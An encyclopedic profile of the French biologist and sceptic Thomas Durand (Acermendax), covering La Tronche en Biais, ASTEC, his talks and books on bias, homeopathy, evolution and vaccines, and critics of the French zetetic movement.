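# Thomas Durand (Acermendax): biologist, author and co-founder of La Tronche en Biais

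## From biology to full-time teaching of critical thinking

Thomas C. Durand is a French doctor of biology who teaches critical thinking to the general public. He publishes under the name Acermendax on the website La Menace Théoriste, and he founded the YouTube channel La Tronche en Biais with the musician Vled Tapas. The channel's name is a pun because *tronche* is slang for a face or head, and *biais* means both a slant and a bias. Durand also co-founded ASTEC, the Association pour la Science et la Transmission de l'Esprit Critique (roughly, "association for science and the passing on of critical thinking"). His books include *L'ironie de l'évolution* (2018), about why people resist Darwin's theory.

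### Zetetics and pseudoscience

Durand belongs to a French movement whose members call their practice zetetics (*zététique*), from a Greek word meaning "inquisitive". English speakers would call it scientific scepticism. Le Généraliste, a magazine for French general practitioners, interviewed him about vaccines and described zetetics as "the art of doubt" and the rational study of pseudoscience and "paranormal phenomena". For example, a zetetician who meets a dowser works out how often the dowser should find water by luck alone, then runs a trial to see whether the dowser does better with the rod. The burden of proof is on the dowser, as the person making the claim.

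Sartenaer (2020), who studies science communication, credits the physicist Henri Broch in *Les zététiciens* with bringing the word "zetetics" into French for critical scepticism about the paranormal. He observes that it soon came to cover any use of scientific method, and of reasonable doubt in particular, on subjects such as vaccination, climate change and creationism. He names La Tronche en Biais among the channels that practise zetetics in this broad sense. Their makers teach techniques of "intellectual self-defence", borrowed from logic, mathematics and the study of language, and debunk particular beliefs, such as a flat Earth or a link between the hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis.

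Some teachers treat the first of those jobs as a second meaning of "zetetics". *Science et pseudosciences*, a set of slides from CPPM, a particle-physics laboratory in Marseille, defines zetetics in this second sense as the teaching of critical thinking and of how science works. The slides present critical thinking as a set of tools for defending oneself that should not be used to attack. Their subjects extend well beyond ghosts and spoon-bending to misleading statistics, alternative therapies, conflicts of interest and the way media produce opinion.

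Pseudoscience is a body of claims that its supporters present as scientific but that does not meet science's standards of evidence. A horoscope that a newspaper prints for fun is not pseudoscience, since nobody presents it as a research finding. But when an astrologer claims that planetary positions predict personality and cites statistics to show it, scientific standards apply. A mistaken scientific paper is not pseudoscience either, if its writers tested the claim fairly and the claim failed.

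CPPM's first pointer for recognising a pseudoscience is that it does not fit with the rest of scientific knowledge. Young-Earth creationism is a good example, because it can be true only if geology, astronomy and nuclear physics are all badly wrong about dates. But continental drift also conflicted with what most geologists believed when Alfred Wegener proposed it, and it turned out to be right. A claim that conflicts with established knowledge therefore needs more evidence, but the conflict does not prove it false.

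### From research to La Tronche en Biais

According to the biographical note on the *Thomas C. Durand* page of Cairn.info, a French platform for academic journals and books, Durand completed a doctorate in biology and had "a spell in the research world" before co-founding ASTEC. The association's rationale, according to the note, is that human reasoning has shortcomings, so people need to acquire a method for exploring the world, and science is that method. On this view, teaching people more biology is not enough, because someone can know many facts and still weigh them badly. This partly explains why so much of a biologist's channel is about psychology and logic.

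His partner in the channel, Vled Tapas, is primarily a musician and was once a doctoral student in musicology, according to TheTVDB's *Vled Tapas*, an entry in a user-edited television database. Tapas also created *Set Barré*, a show of covers and analyses of music from popular culture, especially video games. The same entry credits Tapas and Durand as creators and co-authors of La Tronche en Biais and describes the channel's subject as zetetics, with a particular interest in cognitive biases, the systematic tendencies of human judgement that can lead to error.

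The channel dates from the mid-2010s, and its output grew quickly. TheTVDB's *La Tronche en Biais* (2018) lists 4 episodes for 2014, 35 for 2015, 53 for 2016 and 33 for 2017, with an average length of 58 minutes. These figures imply about 120 hours of video in a little over three years, a lot for a spare-time project. They are only a rough guide, because volunteers compiled the entry, which wrongly gives the country of origin as the United States and marks the series as having ended in December 2017.

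The work continued. IMDb's entry for *La Tronche en Live*, also written by users, credits Durand as creator of the channel's series of long interviews and debates. It dates the series from 2015 and lists 152 episodes, the latest from 2024. The cast list includes Tapas and Loki Jackal.

ASTEC later employed Tapas as its accessibility manager, with particular responsibility for making material available in French Sign Language. The two founders' roles therefore diverged somewhat. Tapas remained a co-author, while Durand ran the association and remained its main public speaker.

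### ASTEC

When Le Généraliste interviewed Durand, he was ASTEC's director and was devoting himself to popularising science. He said the association generally analysed beliefs and anti-science discourse. The interview was prompted by his reply to a video in which a mother gave her reasons for not vaccinating her son. Her video had reached a million views, and many commenters praised her courage. Durand made the reply with a doctor and a doctoral student in immunology, both from other YouTube channels, so that people with relevant training could go through the medical claims with him.

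Durand told the magazine that people who distrust vaccines are not idiots and that doubt is normal, but that they rely on poor sources, mostly anecdotes and emotional testimony. He accepted that research on adjuvants (substances that strengthen the immune response to a vaccine) should perhaps continue. He was more critical of the mother, who was proud of having got her unvaccinated son into a crèche. He objected that she was putting other people's children at risk.

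Durand gave several causes for the wider mistrust. France had been through a number of health scandals, and he did not blame people for growing wary of official statements. Parents also find it unpleasant to watch someone inject a healthy child with pieces of a virus. Vaccination has made tetanus and measles deaths so rare in France that parents have forgotten the danger of these diseases, while they keep hearing about adjuvants and a link with autism, which is false. He added a more local grievance, that parents could no longer buy the compulsory vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio on its own.

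He then went through the errors of reasoning that he saw at work:

- Confirmation bias leads people to find an argument convincing because it agrees with what they already think.
- Opponents of vaccination appeal to authority selectively. They dismiss the doctors who recommend vaccines, then treat the one doctor who shares their doubts as necessarily right.
- People remember a vivid story and neglect the size of the sample. A string of anecdotes does not amount to a study with statistics.
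- Survivorship bias leaves the failures out of the count. Some people never wear a seat belt and are still alive, which is no reason to stop wearing one, and the same goes for "I am not vaccinated and I am in good health".

The seat-belt comparison is the most useful of these, I think most readers would agree, because it needs no medical knowledge to follow.

 It also carries over directly to other subjects, such as a diet or a financial scheme whose disappointed customers stay quiet.

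Sartenaer reports that online zeteticians live mainly on donations from fans, and sees something like a conflict of interest in this, since creators may come to indulge their donors. The remark concerns the field in general, not ASTEC's accounts. Donors to a sceptical channel presumably want scepticism, so the pressure would mainly affect which targets a presenter chooses and how readily the presenter criticises views that the audience shares.

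### Talks and lectures

The work spread beyond YouTube early on. In *La Galaxie Sceptique*, a directory of sceptical resources on Durand's website, Christophe Michel, who makes the channel Hygiène Mentale, lists eight talks from 2015 to 2018. They come after a heading for works by Acermendax, but Michel names no speaker for any of them. The list is therefore safer evidence of where the circle around the site found audiences than of where Durand himself spoke.

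| Date | Subject | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2015 | Introduction to zetetics | Néocast, Strasbourg |
| July 2015 | Scepticism in history | Nota Bene convention, Montbazon |
| 21 November 2015 | "The brain in the box" | Vulgarizators 2.0, ENS de Lyon |
| 5 July 2016 | Single-cause explanations | Congress of science museums and centres, Nantes |
| July 2016 | Whether the Middle Ages really existed | Nota Bene convention, Montbazon |
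| 22 December 2016 | Beliefs and cult-like abuses on the internet | Vidéosciences festival, Paris |
| 19 February 2017 | What counts as proof | Play Azur Festival, Nice |
| 17 November 2018 | Whether pseudoscience has won on the internet | Fiftieth anniversary of AFIS, Paris |

Most of these events drew people who already liked science videos or popular history. The Nantes congress brought together professionals from museums and science centres. The audience for the last talk was an older generation of sceptics from the Association française pour l'information scientifique (AFIS), which dates from 1968 and publishes the magazine *Science et pseudo-sciences*.

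Institut Pascal's notice *Public Conference* (2022) names Durand, for ASTEC, as the speaker at a later lecture, "La Science des Balivernes" ("the science of nonsense"), announced for the evening of 10 November 2022. The institute, part of Université Paris-Saclay, offered the lecture free to the public during a symposium on astroparticle physics.

Durand has also spoken to pharmacists, many of whom had faced hostile or doubting patients during the Covid-19 pandemic, and sometimes doubters on their own staff. *Comment combattre les croyances erronées*, in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, reports his talk at a national day for the profession. He started from the premise that very intelligent people can believe false things. He argued that people respond to strong, immediate information and to emotion, and look for beliefs that calm their anxieties or protect their self-esteem. They also follow social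 rules more readily than logical ones, he said, and see causes everywhere, so they easily miss confounding variables, third factors that produce both of the things they have connected.

Much of the talk was about testimony. Durand told the pharmacists that a thousand anecdotes do not prove a general rule any more than one does, and that people whom a treatment has failed seldom report it, while those who died cannot. Repetition adds to the problem because people come to believe claims they encounter often.

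Deciding how a professional should respond is harder. Durand cited the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini's principle that refuting nonsense takes more energy than producing it. One remedy is a Socratic conversation, in which the pharmacist listens, asks questions and restates the patient's claims so that the patient can examine the reasons for them. Durand thought this could help, but he estimated that a person might manage it with about twenty people in a lifetime, and he doubted that it was part of a pharmacist's job. He had recommended a similar approach to general practitioners, telling them to grant that doubt is healthy and to ask worried parents which sources they trust. A family doctor who sees the same parents for years has more opportunity to do that than a pharmacist serving a queue.

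He fell back on advising pharmacists to lead by example. They should, he said, make clear the chain of knowledge behind what they do and not tolerate anything ineffective in their own workplace. Otherwise, he warned, patients will have no reason to believe them when they really need to.

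## Proof, bias and evolution in Durand's books

Durand has written at least seven books on science and belief since 2018. He is also a novelist and playwright, according to *Skepticism & Cognitive Biases*, a University of Montpellier notice for one of his lectures.

- *L'ironie de l'évolution* ("The irony of evolution"), Seuil, 8 February 2018.
- *Quand est-ce qu'on biaise ?* (roughly "When are we biased?", with a pun on a coarse question about sex), humenSciences, 2019.
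- *Connaissez-vous l'homéopathie ?* ("Do you know about homeopathy?"), Éditions Matériologiques, 2019.
- *La science des balivernes* ("The science of nonsense"), humenSciences, 26 May 2021.
- *Pyramidologie*, a short book on theories about the pyramids, Book-e-Book, 21 November 2021.
- *L'esprit critique pour les nuls* ("Critical thinking for dummies"), First, 17 November 2023 in a Canadian bookseller's catalogue.
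- *Dieu, la contre-enquête* ("God, the counter-investigation"), in print by January 2024, when a book-length reply came out.

Cairn.info also lists journal articles that he wrote with Vled Tapas, Thibault Renard and Faustine Boulay of the Université de Liège, as well as an article and a book written with Frédéric Tomas of Tilburg University. The book may be one of the seven.

### Proof and who owes it

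In *La science des balivernes*, Durand (2021) argues that how sure we feel about a belief has no direct relation to whether it is true. His publisher's summary gives four examples of nonsense: the Great Wall of China is the only human construction visible from the Moon, vaccines cause autism, we use only 10% of our brains, and more babies are born on full-moon nights. Many people are sure of at least one of these without knowing how anyone could have established it.

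The four claims need different kinds of evidence. Arithmetic is enough to test whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The naked eye can separate two points about a sixtieth of a degree apart, and at the Moon's distance of 384,000 kilometres that angle spans about 110 kilometres. The wall is a few metres wide, more than ten thousand times too narrow. A long line is easier to see than a dot, but not by nearly enough to make up that difference.

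Calculation can't settle the claim about births, so someone has to count them. A fair test would compare full-moon nights with other nights over several years of a hospital's records. It would also have to compare the same days of the week, because doctors schedule planned caesareans on working days. Durand complained to the pharmacists that anecdotes involve no such counting or comparison, and even a large number of stories about busy full moons leaves out the quiet ones.

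A midwife who says that the full moon brings on labour has to provide evidence, even if a colleague who merely doubts it doesn't have to provide any yet. If nobody had to support a claim before others took it seriously, people could make claims much faster than anyone could check them. But the burden of proof only determines who has to provide the evidence. If the colleague claims that the Moon has no effect at all, that claim needs the same kind of evidence.

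An unproved claim may still be true. Nobody has shown that there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, and the sensible response is to wait for evidence. But there is already good evidence against the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Brain scans show activity throughout the brain, and injuries to most parts of it impair something.

Some people do offer evidence, but it is weak. Durand (2021), in *Pyramidologie*, covers more than forty of them, from the seventeenth-century astronomer John Greaves to the contemporary French writer Jacques Grimault. According to the publisher's summary, their theories draw on ancient units of measurement, pi, the golden ratio, a lost continent and visitors from space. Durand recounts the theories, then explains where the reasoning fails. Michel notes that Durand's publisher, Book-e-Book, also publishes a series on zetetics and critical thinking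 that Henri Broch created.

The argument from pi uses real numbers. The Great Pyramid's base measured about 230.3 metres a side, and its original height was about 146.6 metres. Dividing the perimeter by the height gives 6.28, or twice pi. Dividing the sloping height of a face by half the base gives 1.62, the golden ratio. These results make it look as if the builders knew both numbers and hid them in the pyramid's dimensions.

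Egyptian builders measured a slope by how far it ran horizontally for each cubit of height, and a cubit was seven palms. A run of five and a half palms gives a perimeter-to-height ratio of 44/7, or 6.286, and a value of 1.619 for the other ratio. One ordinary choice of slope therefore produces both coincidences, so they cannot count as two separate pieces of evidence for secret knowledge. Anyone who keeps looking will find more coincidences, because ten measurements of a building yield 45 ratios, even without squaring them or changing the units.

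### How biases keep beliefs alive

A doctoral school and a geosciences laboratory organised Durand's Montpellier lecture. In its notice for the lecture, the University of Montpellier describes biases as blind spots in our rationality that let beliefs survive debunking. It tells the audience, presumably scientists, that nobody is immune and that certain beliefs "turn our intelligence against us". Clever people are better at finding reasons, including reasons for something false.

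Confirmation bias accounts for much of this, since it affects what people notice and remember as well as which arguments convince them. In the maternity ward, it can work without anyone lying. Suppose a ward averages eight births a day and births fall at random. It will have twelve or more births on about 41 days a year, and on average one or two of those days will coincide with a full moon. Staff who know the story will remember those nights, but they have no reason to remember the other 39 or 40 crowded days, or the eleven or so full moons when nothing much happened. Each year therefore seems to add evidence for the story, even though the births are random.

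A biased belief can still be true. A mother may be certain that her son is the best violinist in his school, and she would probably think so no matter how he played. Her bias is a reason to give her opinion little weight and to have judges listen from behind a screen, but he may still be the best.

In the lecture notice, Durand suggests modest remedies. People can learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to go wrong, suspend judgement and ask themselves better questions. In his account, we are the people most likely to fool ourselves. *L'esprit critique pour les nuls* (Durand, 2023) covers critical thinking for the French counterpart of the *For Dummies* series, whose readers expect practical help.

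In *La science des balivernes*, Durand also argues that we are vulnerable to other people's errors because humans are an extremely social species. Trusting others helped our ancestors survive. A child who believes an adult about a poisonous berry, for example, does not have to taste it. But the same trust makes us targets for swindlers. Nonsense also has the advantage of being exciting or consoling, while true statements are often cautious and a little dull.

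He concludes that we need a science of nonsense just as we have a science of disease-causing microbes. The comparison works for transmission, since a rumour, like a virus, can spread widely without benefiting its host. It is less useful for telling good ideas from bad, because true claims also spread from person to person and some are exciting, so someone has to show that a claim is false before treating it as an infection. The publisher adds that Durand wants to strengthen readers' critical defences without having them reject their intuitions completely, and that the book includes experiments for readers to try.

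### Explanations with a single cause

Durand told the pharmacists that people see causes everywhere and overlook third factors. The warning covers two mistakes that are easy to run together.

A person can pick the wrong cause for an event. The first signs of autism often become noticeable in a child's second year, and children receive several vaccines at around that age. Many parents will therefore notice the signs soon after an injection, even if the injection did not cause them. Only a comparison with unvaccinated children of the same age can separate the effect of the vaccine from the effect of age.

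A person can also mistake one real cause for the only one. When Durand explained to Le Généraliste why French parents distrust vaccines, he gave several reasons, including health scandals, forgotten diseases and irritation at no longer being able to buy one vaccine separately. A health minister who treated any one of these as the whole explanation would choose the wrong policy. Good information about adjuvants, for example, does not help a parent who objects to the lack of choice.

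Some things have one cause that matters. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and doctors were wrong about it for a long time partly because they also blamed bad air, damp and idleness. A single-cause explanation deserves suspicion when the outcome is something like public opinion, which many people form for different reasons. Even then, the suspicion only justifies looking for other causes.

### Evolution and resistance to it

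In biology, evolution is a change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. Natural selection is one way it happens. In a colony of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic. The drug kills most of the others, the survivors divide, and soon nearly the whole colony is resistant. No individual bacterium adapted because it needed to, though people often picture evolution that way. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that was neither, so the common belief that humans descend from chimpanzees is also mistaken.

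In *L'ironie de l'évolution*, Durand uses the theory of evolution to explain why people have trouble with it. The publisher's summary describes this as a paradox: the evolution of our brains explains why we resist the idea of evolution, so our resistance is a striking illustration of the theory. The summary also applies this point to resistance to scientific theories in general.

The argument is plausible. Our ancestors dealt with other people and with tools, so they benefited from assuming that a useful object had a maker and a purpose. Someone with that habit will look at an eye and infer a designer. People in the Stone Age also gained little from being able to picture a million generations. If this is right, a person can understand natural selection well and still find it hard to believe.

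However, it adds little to the evidence that evolution happened. Defenders of other theories can explain away their critics too. Some of Freud's followers attributed disbelief in psychoanalysis to the repression it described, but this did not make psychoanalysis correct. The case for evolution rests on fossils, anatomy and DNA. For example, humans and chimpanzees carry many remnants of ancient viruses at the same places in their chromosomes, as one would expect if both had inherited them from a common ancestor. Given that evidence, it is reasonable to ask why people still doubt evolution.

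Evolved psychology also cannot be the whole answer to that question if Durand's warning about single causes applies to it. Acceptance of evolution is much higher in France than in Turkey, but French and Turkish people have the same kind of brain, so religion, schooling and politics have to explain the difference. Evolved psychology can still explain why creationism comes easily to people.

Durand therefore defends evolution in his books as a scientific theory that many people resist. He also uses it to explain human credulity, both in the 2018 book and in the argument about trust in *La science des balivernes*. This explanation is less secure than his defence of the theory. Psychologists can test how people today respond to a confident stranger, but they cannot observe how Stone Age people decided whom to believe.

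### Homeopathy

Durand's book on homeopathy came out in 2019, the year the French government decided to stop reimbursing homeopathic products. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann devised homeopathy in the late eighteenth century. Its principle is that a substance that causes certain symptoms in a healthy person can, after extreme dilution, cure similar symptoms in a sick one. The dispute is over whether these products treat illness better than identical products without the homeopathic preparation.

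French packets give the dilution in "CH", where each unit is a hundredfold dilution, so 12 CH means the original substance has been diluted by a factor of 10²⁴. If the process began with a mole of the substance, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules, the final liquid probably contains none of them at 13 CH and almost certainly none at 30 CH. Homeopaths therefore have to say that water or sugar keeps an effect after the substance has gone, which conflicts with a great deal of chemistry.

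That makes the claim improbable, but only trials can show whether patients do better. Personal experience is particularly misleading here because, as Durand told the pharmacists, people whom a treatment has failed seldom report it. Patients also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. His advice that pharmacists should tolerate nothing ineffective in their own workplace clearly applies to the homeopathic granules sold in French pharmacies.

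Philippe Marchat, a general practitioner who has practised homeopathy for more than thirty years, defends it in *Homéopathie nous aurait-on menti* (2020), though not in reply to Durand in particular. He answers twenty common criticisms and complains that the public debate has become a confused choice between "for" and "against". His publisher points out that homeopathy has been in use for over two hundred years and that millions of French people take it.

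Marchat is partly right about the debate, because it mixes several questions. A long consultation with a sympathetic doctor may well help a patient, and a sceptic can accept that without accepting any claim about the granules. But whether the granules work better than plain sugar is a yes-or-no question. Two centuries of use cannot answer it, since bloodletting was used for far longer.

### God

*Les travers de la Zététique* (Lavagna, 2024) is a 250-page reply aimed at Durand himself and presented as an answer to *Dieu, la contre-enquête*. Matthieu Lavagna, a philosopher and theologian who also wrote *Soyez rationnels, devenez catholique* ("Be rational, become Catholic"), is credited jointly with the Association Marie de Nazareth, a Catholic group.

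According to his publisher's summary, Lavagna argues that serious research and sound reasoning make the Christian faith credible, and he accuses Durand of using fallacies to try to discredit this claim. He also calls zetetics itself an intellectual fraud that uses deceptive methods and damages public trust in science. He maintains that Christian faith is not opposed to reason. This description of Durand's case comes from an opponent, through his publisher's advertising.

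The burden of proof works here much as it does for the claim about the Moon and maternity wards. A believer who says that reason supports God's existence has to give an argument. Finding a flaw in that argument doesn't show that there is no God, which would take a further argument.

But the evidence is of a different kind, and a sceptic trained on dowsers and horoscopes could misjudge it. In one traditional argument, everything that begins to exist has a cause, the universe began to exist, and so the universe has a cause. No laboratory trial will test that. A critic has to attack a premise, perhaps by saying that all our experience of causes comes from things inside the universe and may not apply to the universe as a whole. A defender can reply that a universe appearing from nothing would be stranger still. Even if the defender wins, the conclusion is only that the universe had a cause, and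 getting from there to the God of Christianity takes more argument.

Lavagna could be right about such arguments but still wrong about zetetics. To show that Durand reasoned badly, Lavagna needs to find mistakes in the book. To show fraud, he also needs evidence that Durand misrepresented his opponents or knowingly used bad arguments, and by Lavagna's own standards of reason, the burden of proof is on him.

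## The channel's programmes and its coverage of AI

La Tronche en Biais released its first video on 14 November 2014, according to TheTVDB. In its own description, reproduced on vidIQ's audience statistics page *Listas principales de YouTube* (2025), the channel offers viewers "antivirus software for the mind" and presents science as a systematic search for one's own mistakes.

### The series

The channel makes scripted videos and long conversations with guests. Some of the scripted videos explain how biases work, while the series *Tronche de Fake* debunks particular claims. Crans' *Vulgarisation 8*, part of a student association's viewing guide to French science videos, recommends episodes on Christian creationism, crop circles and geobiology. In France, geobiology usually means the belief that underground streams and invisible lines of force affect the health of people and livestock living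 above them.

According to the guide, its debunkings were chosen to show how varied pseudoscience is. It advises watching the two creationism episodes only after a lesson on epigenetics and non-Mendelian inheritance, evidently because a beginner would struggle with them. It also recommends the channel's documentary *Les lois de l'attraction mentale* ("The laws of mental attraction").

By September 2025 the channel was also using the labels *Vite Fait* ("quickly done") and *Bureau du Bizarre* ("office of the bizarre"). Its subjects included zeteticians themselves, with titles that translate as "This zetetician is irrational!" and "1849: when zeteticians believed the Earth was flat". The second presumably refers to Samuel Rowbotham, an English lecturer who published a flat-Earth pamphlet called *Zetetic Astronomy* in 1849.

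The interviews and debates appear as *Tronche en Live*, and the channel reissues some of them as a podcast, together with another series, *Les Bénéfices du Doute* ("The benefits of the doubt"). On Rephonic, a podcast directory, the makers describe two-hour interviews with more than 150 specialists, including researchers and journalists. Rephonic lists only 30 podcast episodes, while IMDb lists 152 for *Tronche en Live* alone. The makers say they leave some programmes out of the podcast, partly because of their quality.

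Some of the guests are allies, such as Jean-Michel Abrassart, who presents the podcast *Scepticisme Scientifique* and has written a book on the paranormal. Alexandre Moatti discussed his book on conflicts between Islam and science. Another guest, Laurent, runs Stop Mensonges ("stop lies"), a website that promotes many conspiracy theories. His interview was about how we can tell true from false.

That was a sensible question to ask Laurent, because he too says he is exposing lies, and it made him explain how he checks them. But Durand told the pharmacists that people come to believe claims they encounter often. If so, a long interview with a conspiracy theorist can lead viewers to believe his claims even when the host challenges him throughout.

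### The audience

On 25 September 2025 the channel had 304,000 subscribers, 826 videos and just over 60 million views, according to vidIQ. That is an average of about 73,000 views per video, though a few popular ones may account for much of the total. The mother's video about vaccines had a million views when Durand replied to it, about fourteen times that average.

The audience was growing slowly by then. Over the previous 29 days the channel gained about 296,000 views, or some 10,000 a day, and its rounded subscriber count rose by only a thousand. Based on vidIQ's estimates, advertising would have brought in between $440 and $1,330 over that period, less than a month's full-time pay at the French minimum wage. The channel also asks viewers for donations through Tipeee and Patreon.

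### The vaccination video

Durand replied to the mother together with Pauline, the immunology doctoral student behind the channel Un Peu Pointu, and JD, a doctor from the channel Asclépios. Their reply is probably the vaccine debunking that Crans lists as the second *Tronche de Fake*. Durand told Le Généraliste that the mother used every means she could to justify not vaccinating her son. He also listed appeals to emotion among the faults of anti-vaccine arguments.

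His main reply to worries about adjuvants was that not vaccinating is much more dangerous. The worries also don't apply to every vaccine. Tetanus vaccines contain an aluminium salt, but the measles vaccine is a weakened live virus with no adjuvant, so fear of aluminium is no reason to refuse it.

The evidence supports Durand on autism too. Danish researchers followed more than 650,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who had not.

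The argument "I am not vaccinated and I am in good health" suffers from survivorship bias, and it also leaves out the protection that other people's immunity provides. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An outbreak dies out only if each case infects fewer than one person on average, so more than 14 in every 15 people, about 93%, have to be immune. An unvaccinated boy may well stay healthy because other parents have vaccinated their children. Babies in the same crèche who are too young for the measles vaccine also depend on those parents, and the boy adds to the babies' risk, which explains why Durand objected to the crèche place.

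Tetanus is different because the bacterium lives in soil and doesn't pass from person to person. A mother who relies on the other children's vaccinations would be taking a small risk with measles, as long as few others do the same, but her son would have no protection against tetanus.

One of Durand's arguments in the interview is weaker. He said we can trust medicine because rising life expectancy shows that it works. But clean water, better food and safer work also lengthen lives, and by his own standards he should be wary of crediting one cause. Even if medicine deserved all the credit, that wouldn't show that a particular vaccine is safe. Trials of that vaccine, and records of the disease before and after its introduction, are much better evidence.

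### The debate on offshore wind

In February 2022 Durand took part in a public debate on offshore wind at La Rochelle, where he discussed how to explain energy questions. Offshore wind is a harder subject than the factual dispute about vaccines and autism, because people can agree on the facts about wind farms and still want different things.

The organisers originally planned the event for 14 and 15 January. Their programme, published by energiesdelamer.eu (2021), gave La Tronche en Biais an hour and a half for a debate on whether energy and biodiversity can be reconciled. It also included a round table of YouTubers on explaining energy to the public and a mock trial on whether France was sacrificing the ocean to its energy transition.

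Science can answer part of the biodiversity question. Biologists can count the birds that turbines kill, measure how far porpoises flee from construction noise and record which animals settle on the foundations. They then need to assess other sources of electricity in the same way, including the harm a gas-fired power station does through climate change.

A country can't decide how many bird deaths to accept in return for cleaner electricity just by counting dead birds. A fisherman who opposes a wind farm may understand the evidence well and not want to lose his fishing grounds. Teaching him about confirmation bias would not address his objection, and he would be right to find it insulting.

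### AI

The channel had covered AI by September 2025, in a video whose title translates as "The 'Pope of AI': is Luc Julia a media impostor?" On 25 September, vidIQ listed it among the channel's five latest uploads. The channel has averaged about six videos a month, so this one was probably published in September or late August.

This is weak evidence of what Durand thinks about AI. The title is a question about one man's standing in the media, and it doesn't commit Durand to any position on chatbots, recommendation algorithms, AI-generated misinformation or catastrophic risk.

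Julia, a French computer scientist, had been making sceptical claims about AI for years. In *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist and the self-driving car never will"), Colombain (2019) reported on a book in which Julia, then a vice-president at Samsung, attacked the marketing of AI. The headline is a quotation from Julia. According to the report, the concept of AI arose in 1956 from a need for research funding, and the American scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky used it to present their work.

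That history has some basis, since McCarthy and Minsky did use the phrase in a 1955 funding proposal. But we can't learn what machines can do from the origin of a name. By 2026, AI systems were doing a great deal of work that had previously required trained professionals. Any remaining disagreement over whether this is real intelligence is mostly about the word.

The forecast about cars was wrong as worded, because driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities since 2020. Julia could defend the narrower claim that no car will ever drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

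By February 2025 he was chief scientific officer at the carmaker Renault and was due to speak at an economic conference in Luxembourg. Delano published an interview with him headlined *There’s no point in developing these big ‘things’ like OpenAI* (2025). The largest general-purpose models have become much more capable since then, which counts against his view, though a small model may still be better for a particular job.

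Mistaken forecasts are a reason to trust Julia less as a guide to AI, but they don't make him an impostor, because that charge concerns his honesty or his qualifications. Delano calls him the designer of the voice assistant Siri, while Colombain calls him one of its inventors. Colombain's description is safer because a team created Siri, but an inflated description in a newspaper may have come from the journalist. To support the charge, a critic would have to show that Julia himself misrepresented his work.

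## French zetetics and the objections to it

### From Nice to YouTube

Henri Broch, a physicist at the University of Nice, began campaigning against paranormal claims in the mid-1970s. His model was James Randi, an American stage magician who exposed self-proclaimed psychics and helped found a committee of sceptics in 1976. Bodin (2021), a communication researcher and severe critic of the zetetic movement, traces it from Broch's campaign onwards in *La zététique ou les usages multiples d'une mise en récit scientiste*.

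Broch's best-known project was a challenge that ran from 1987 to 2002 and eventually offered €200,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal power under controlled conditions. More than 260 people tried and none succeeded. The organisers of such a challenge have to guard against luck as well as cheating. If a guesser had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each test, the chance of at least one winner in 264 tests would be about 23%. With a one-in-a-million chance per test, it would be about one in 3,800.

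Broch also taught undergraduates at Nice, in courses called "zetetics" from 1993. His 2008 handbook sets out 42 principles in 75 pages, including a list of nicknamed errors. The "hoop effect" is circular reasoning. The "well effect" is the use of statements so vague that listeners fill them with details from their own lives, as horoscope readers do. Bodin complains that Broch took the rule about the burden of proof from the American sociologist Marcello Truzzi without crediting him.

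Broch's students took zetetics to other universities. *Pour une didactique de l'esprit critique* (Monvoisin, 2007), a doctoral thesis that Broch co-directed, examined how teachers could use pseudoscience in the media to teach critical thinking. Monvoisin's lectures at Grenoble later drew up to 900 students, while the laboratory at Nice had stopped teaching by 2015.

By then the movement was growing fastest on social networks and taking up new subjects. According to Bodin, it added genetically modified crops with the Séralini affair of 2012, when a French biologist published a paper, later retracted by the journal, reporting tumours in rats fed GM maize. The weedkiller glyphosate followed, then Covid-19 and vaccination. Bodin also lists climate change.

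### Durand's place in the movement

Durand's channel, La Tronche en Biais, was one of several large channels in this second generation. Sartenaer groups it with channels such as Chat Sceptique and Mr. Sam, and in 2020 he put the audience of another, Hygiène Mentale, at 325,000 subscribers.

According to Bodin, most of the newcomers know the founders' ideas only secondhand. Durand has closer ties to the founders, since he published *Pyramidologie* with Book-e-Book, which also publishes Broch. The directory on Durand's website, which Michel compiled, also recommends Broch's books.

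Durand's main contribution was to give the psychology of belief as much attention as the testing of claims. Broch mostly wanted to know whether a dowser could find water, while Durand also asks why the dowser, who is usually sincere, remembers the successes. Teachers can use this part of his work without being interested in the paranormal. La Fabrique d'éduc pop (2024), for example, refers to the channel's video on confirmation bias in its teaching material on conspiracy theories. Durand also brought a biologist's training to evolution and vaccines, and he gave guests two hours to explain themselves.

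Bodin criticises these interviews as a closed circle in which zeteticians question other zeteticians. The channel's team has interviewed several makers of sceptical programmes, but also researchers, journalists and the man behind a conspiracy website, so the criticism doesn't describe this channel well.

### Social disputes as errors of reasoning

Bodin's most serious objection is that zeteticians attribute political conflict to ignorance. People who oppose a technology may have different interests from those who profit from it, or weigh its risks differently. A sceptic who blames their opposition on irrational fear misdescribes the conflict and gives himself a reason not to listen to them.

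Bodin's main evidence is *Devenez sorciers, devenez savants*, a 2002 book by Broch and the Nobel-winning physicist Georges Charpak. In a chapter of about fifteen pages on radioactivity, they accuse Greenpeace and CRIRAD, a French group that measures radiation, of exploiting public credulity by raising the alarm over negligible contamination. According to Bodin, they quote no statement by either group that does this. They also leave out Greenpeace's concerns about the age and safety of nuclear plants, which a comparison with natural radioactivity doesn't address.

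He finds a similar fault in their use of a 1986 study by the sociologists Daniel Boy and Guy Michelat, who found that primary-school teachers were the group most likely to believe in astrology and the paranormal. They related such beliefs partly to religious practice, and added that believers wanted science to open up to other ways of thinking more than they rejected it. Broch and Charpak kept the figure about teachers, left out the interpretation and concluded that education did not protect people from superstition.

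This is good evidence against two physicists in 2002, but much weaker evidence about people who started making videos twelve years later. Bodin's article does not name Durand.

Durand's record is mixed on this point. He told Le Généraliste that distrust of vaccines had social causes, but he also spent much of the interview discussing errors of reasoning. This focus was fair, because the mother he was answering had made factual claims about vaccines, and whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

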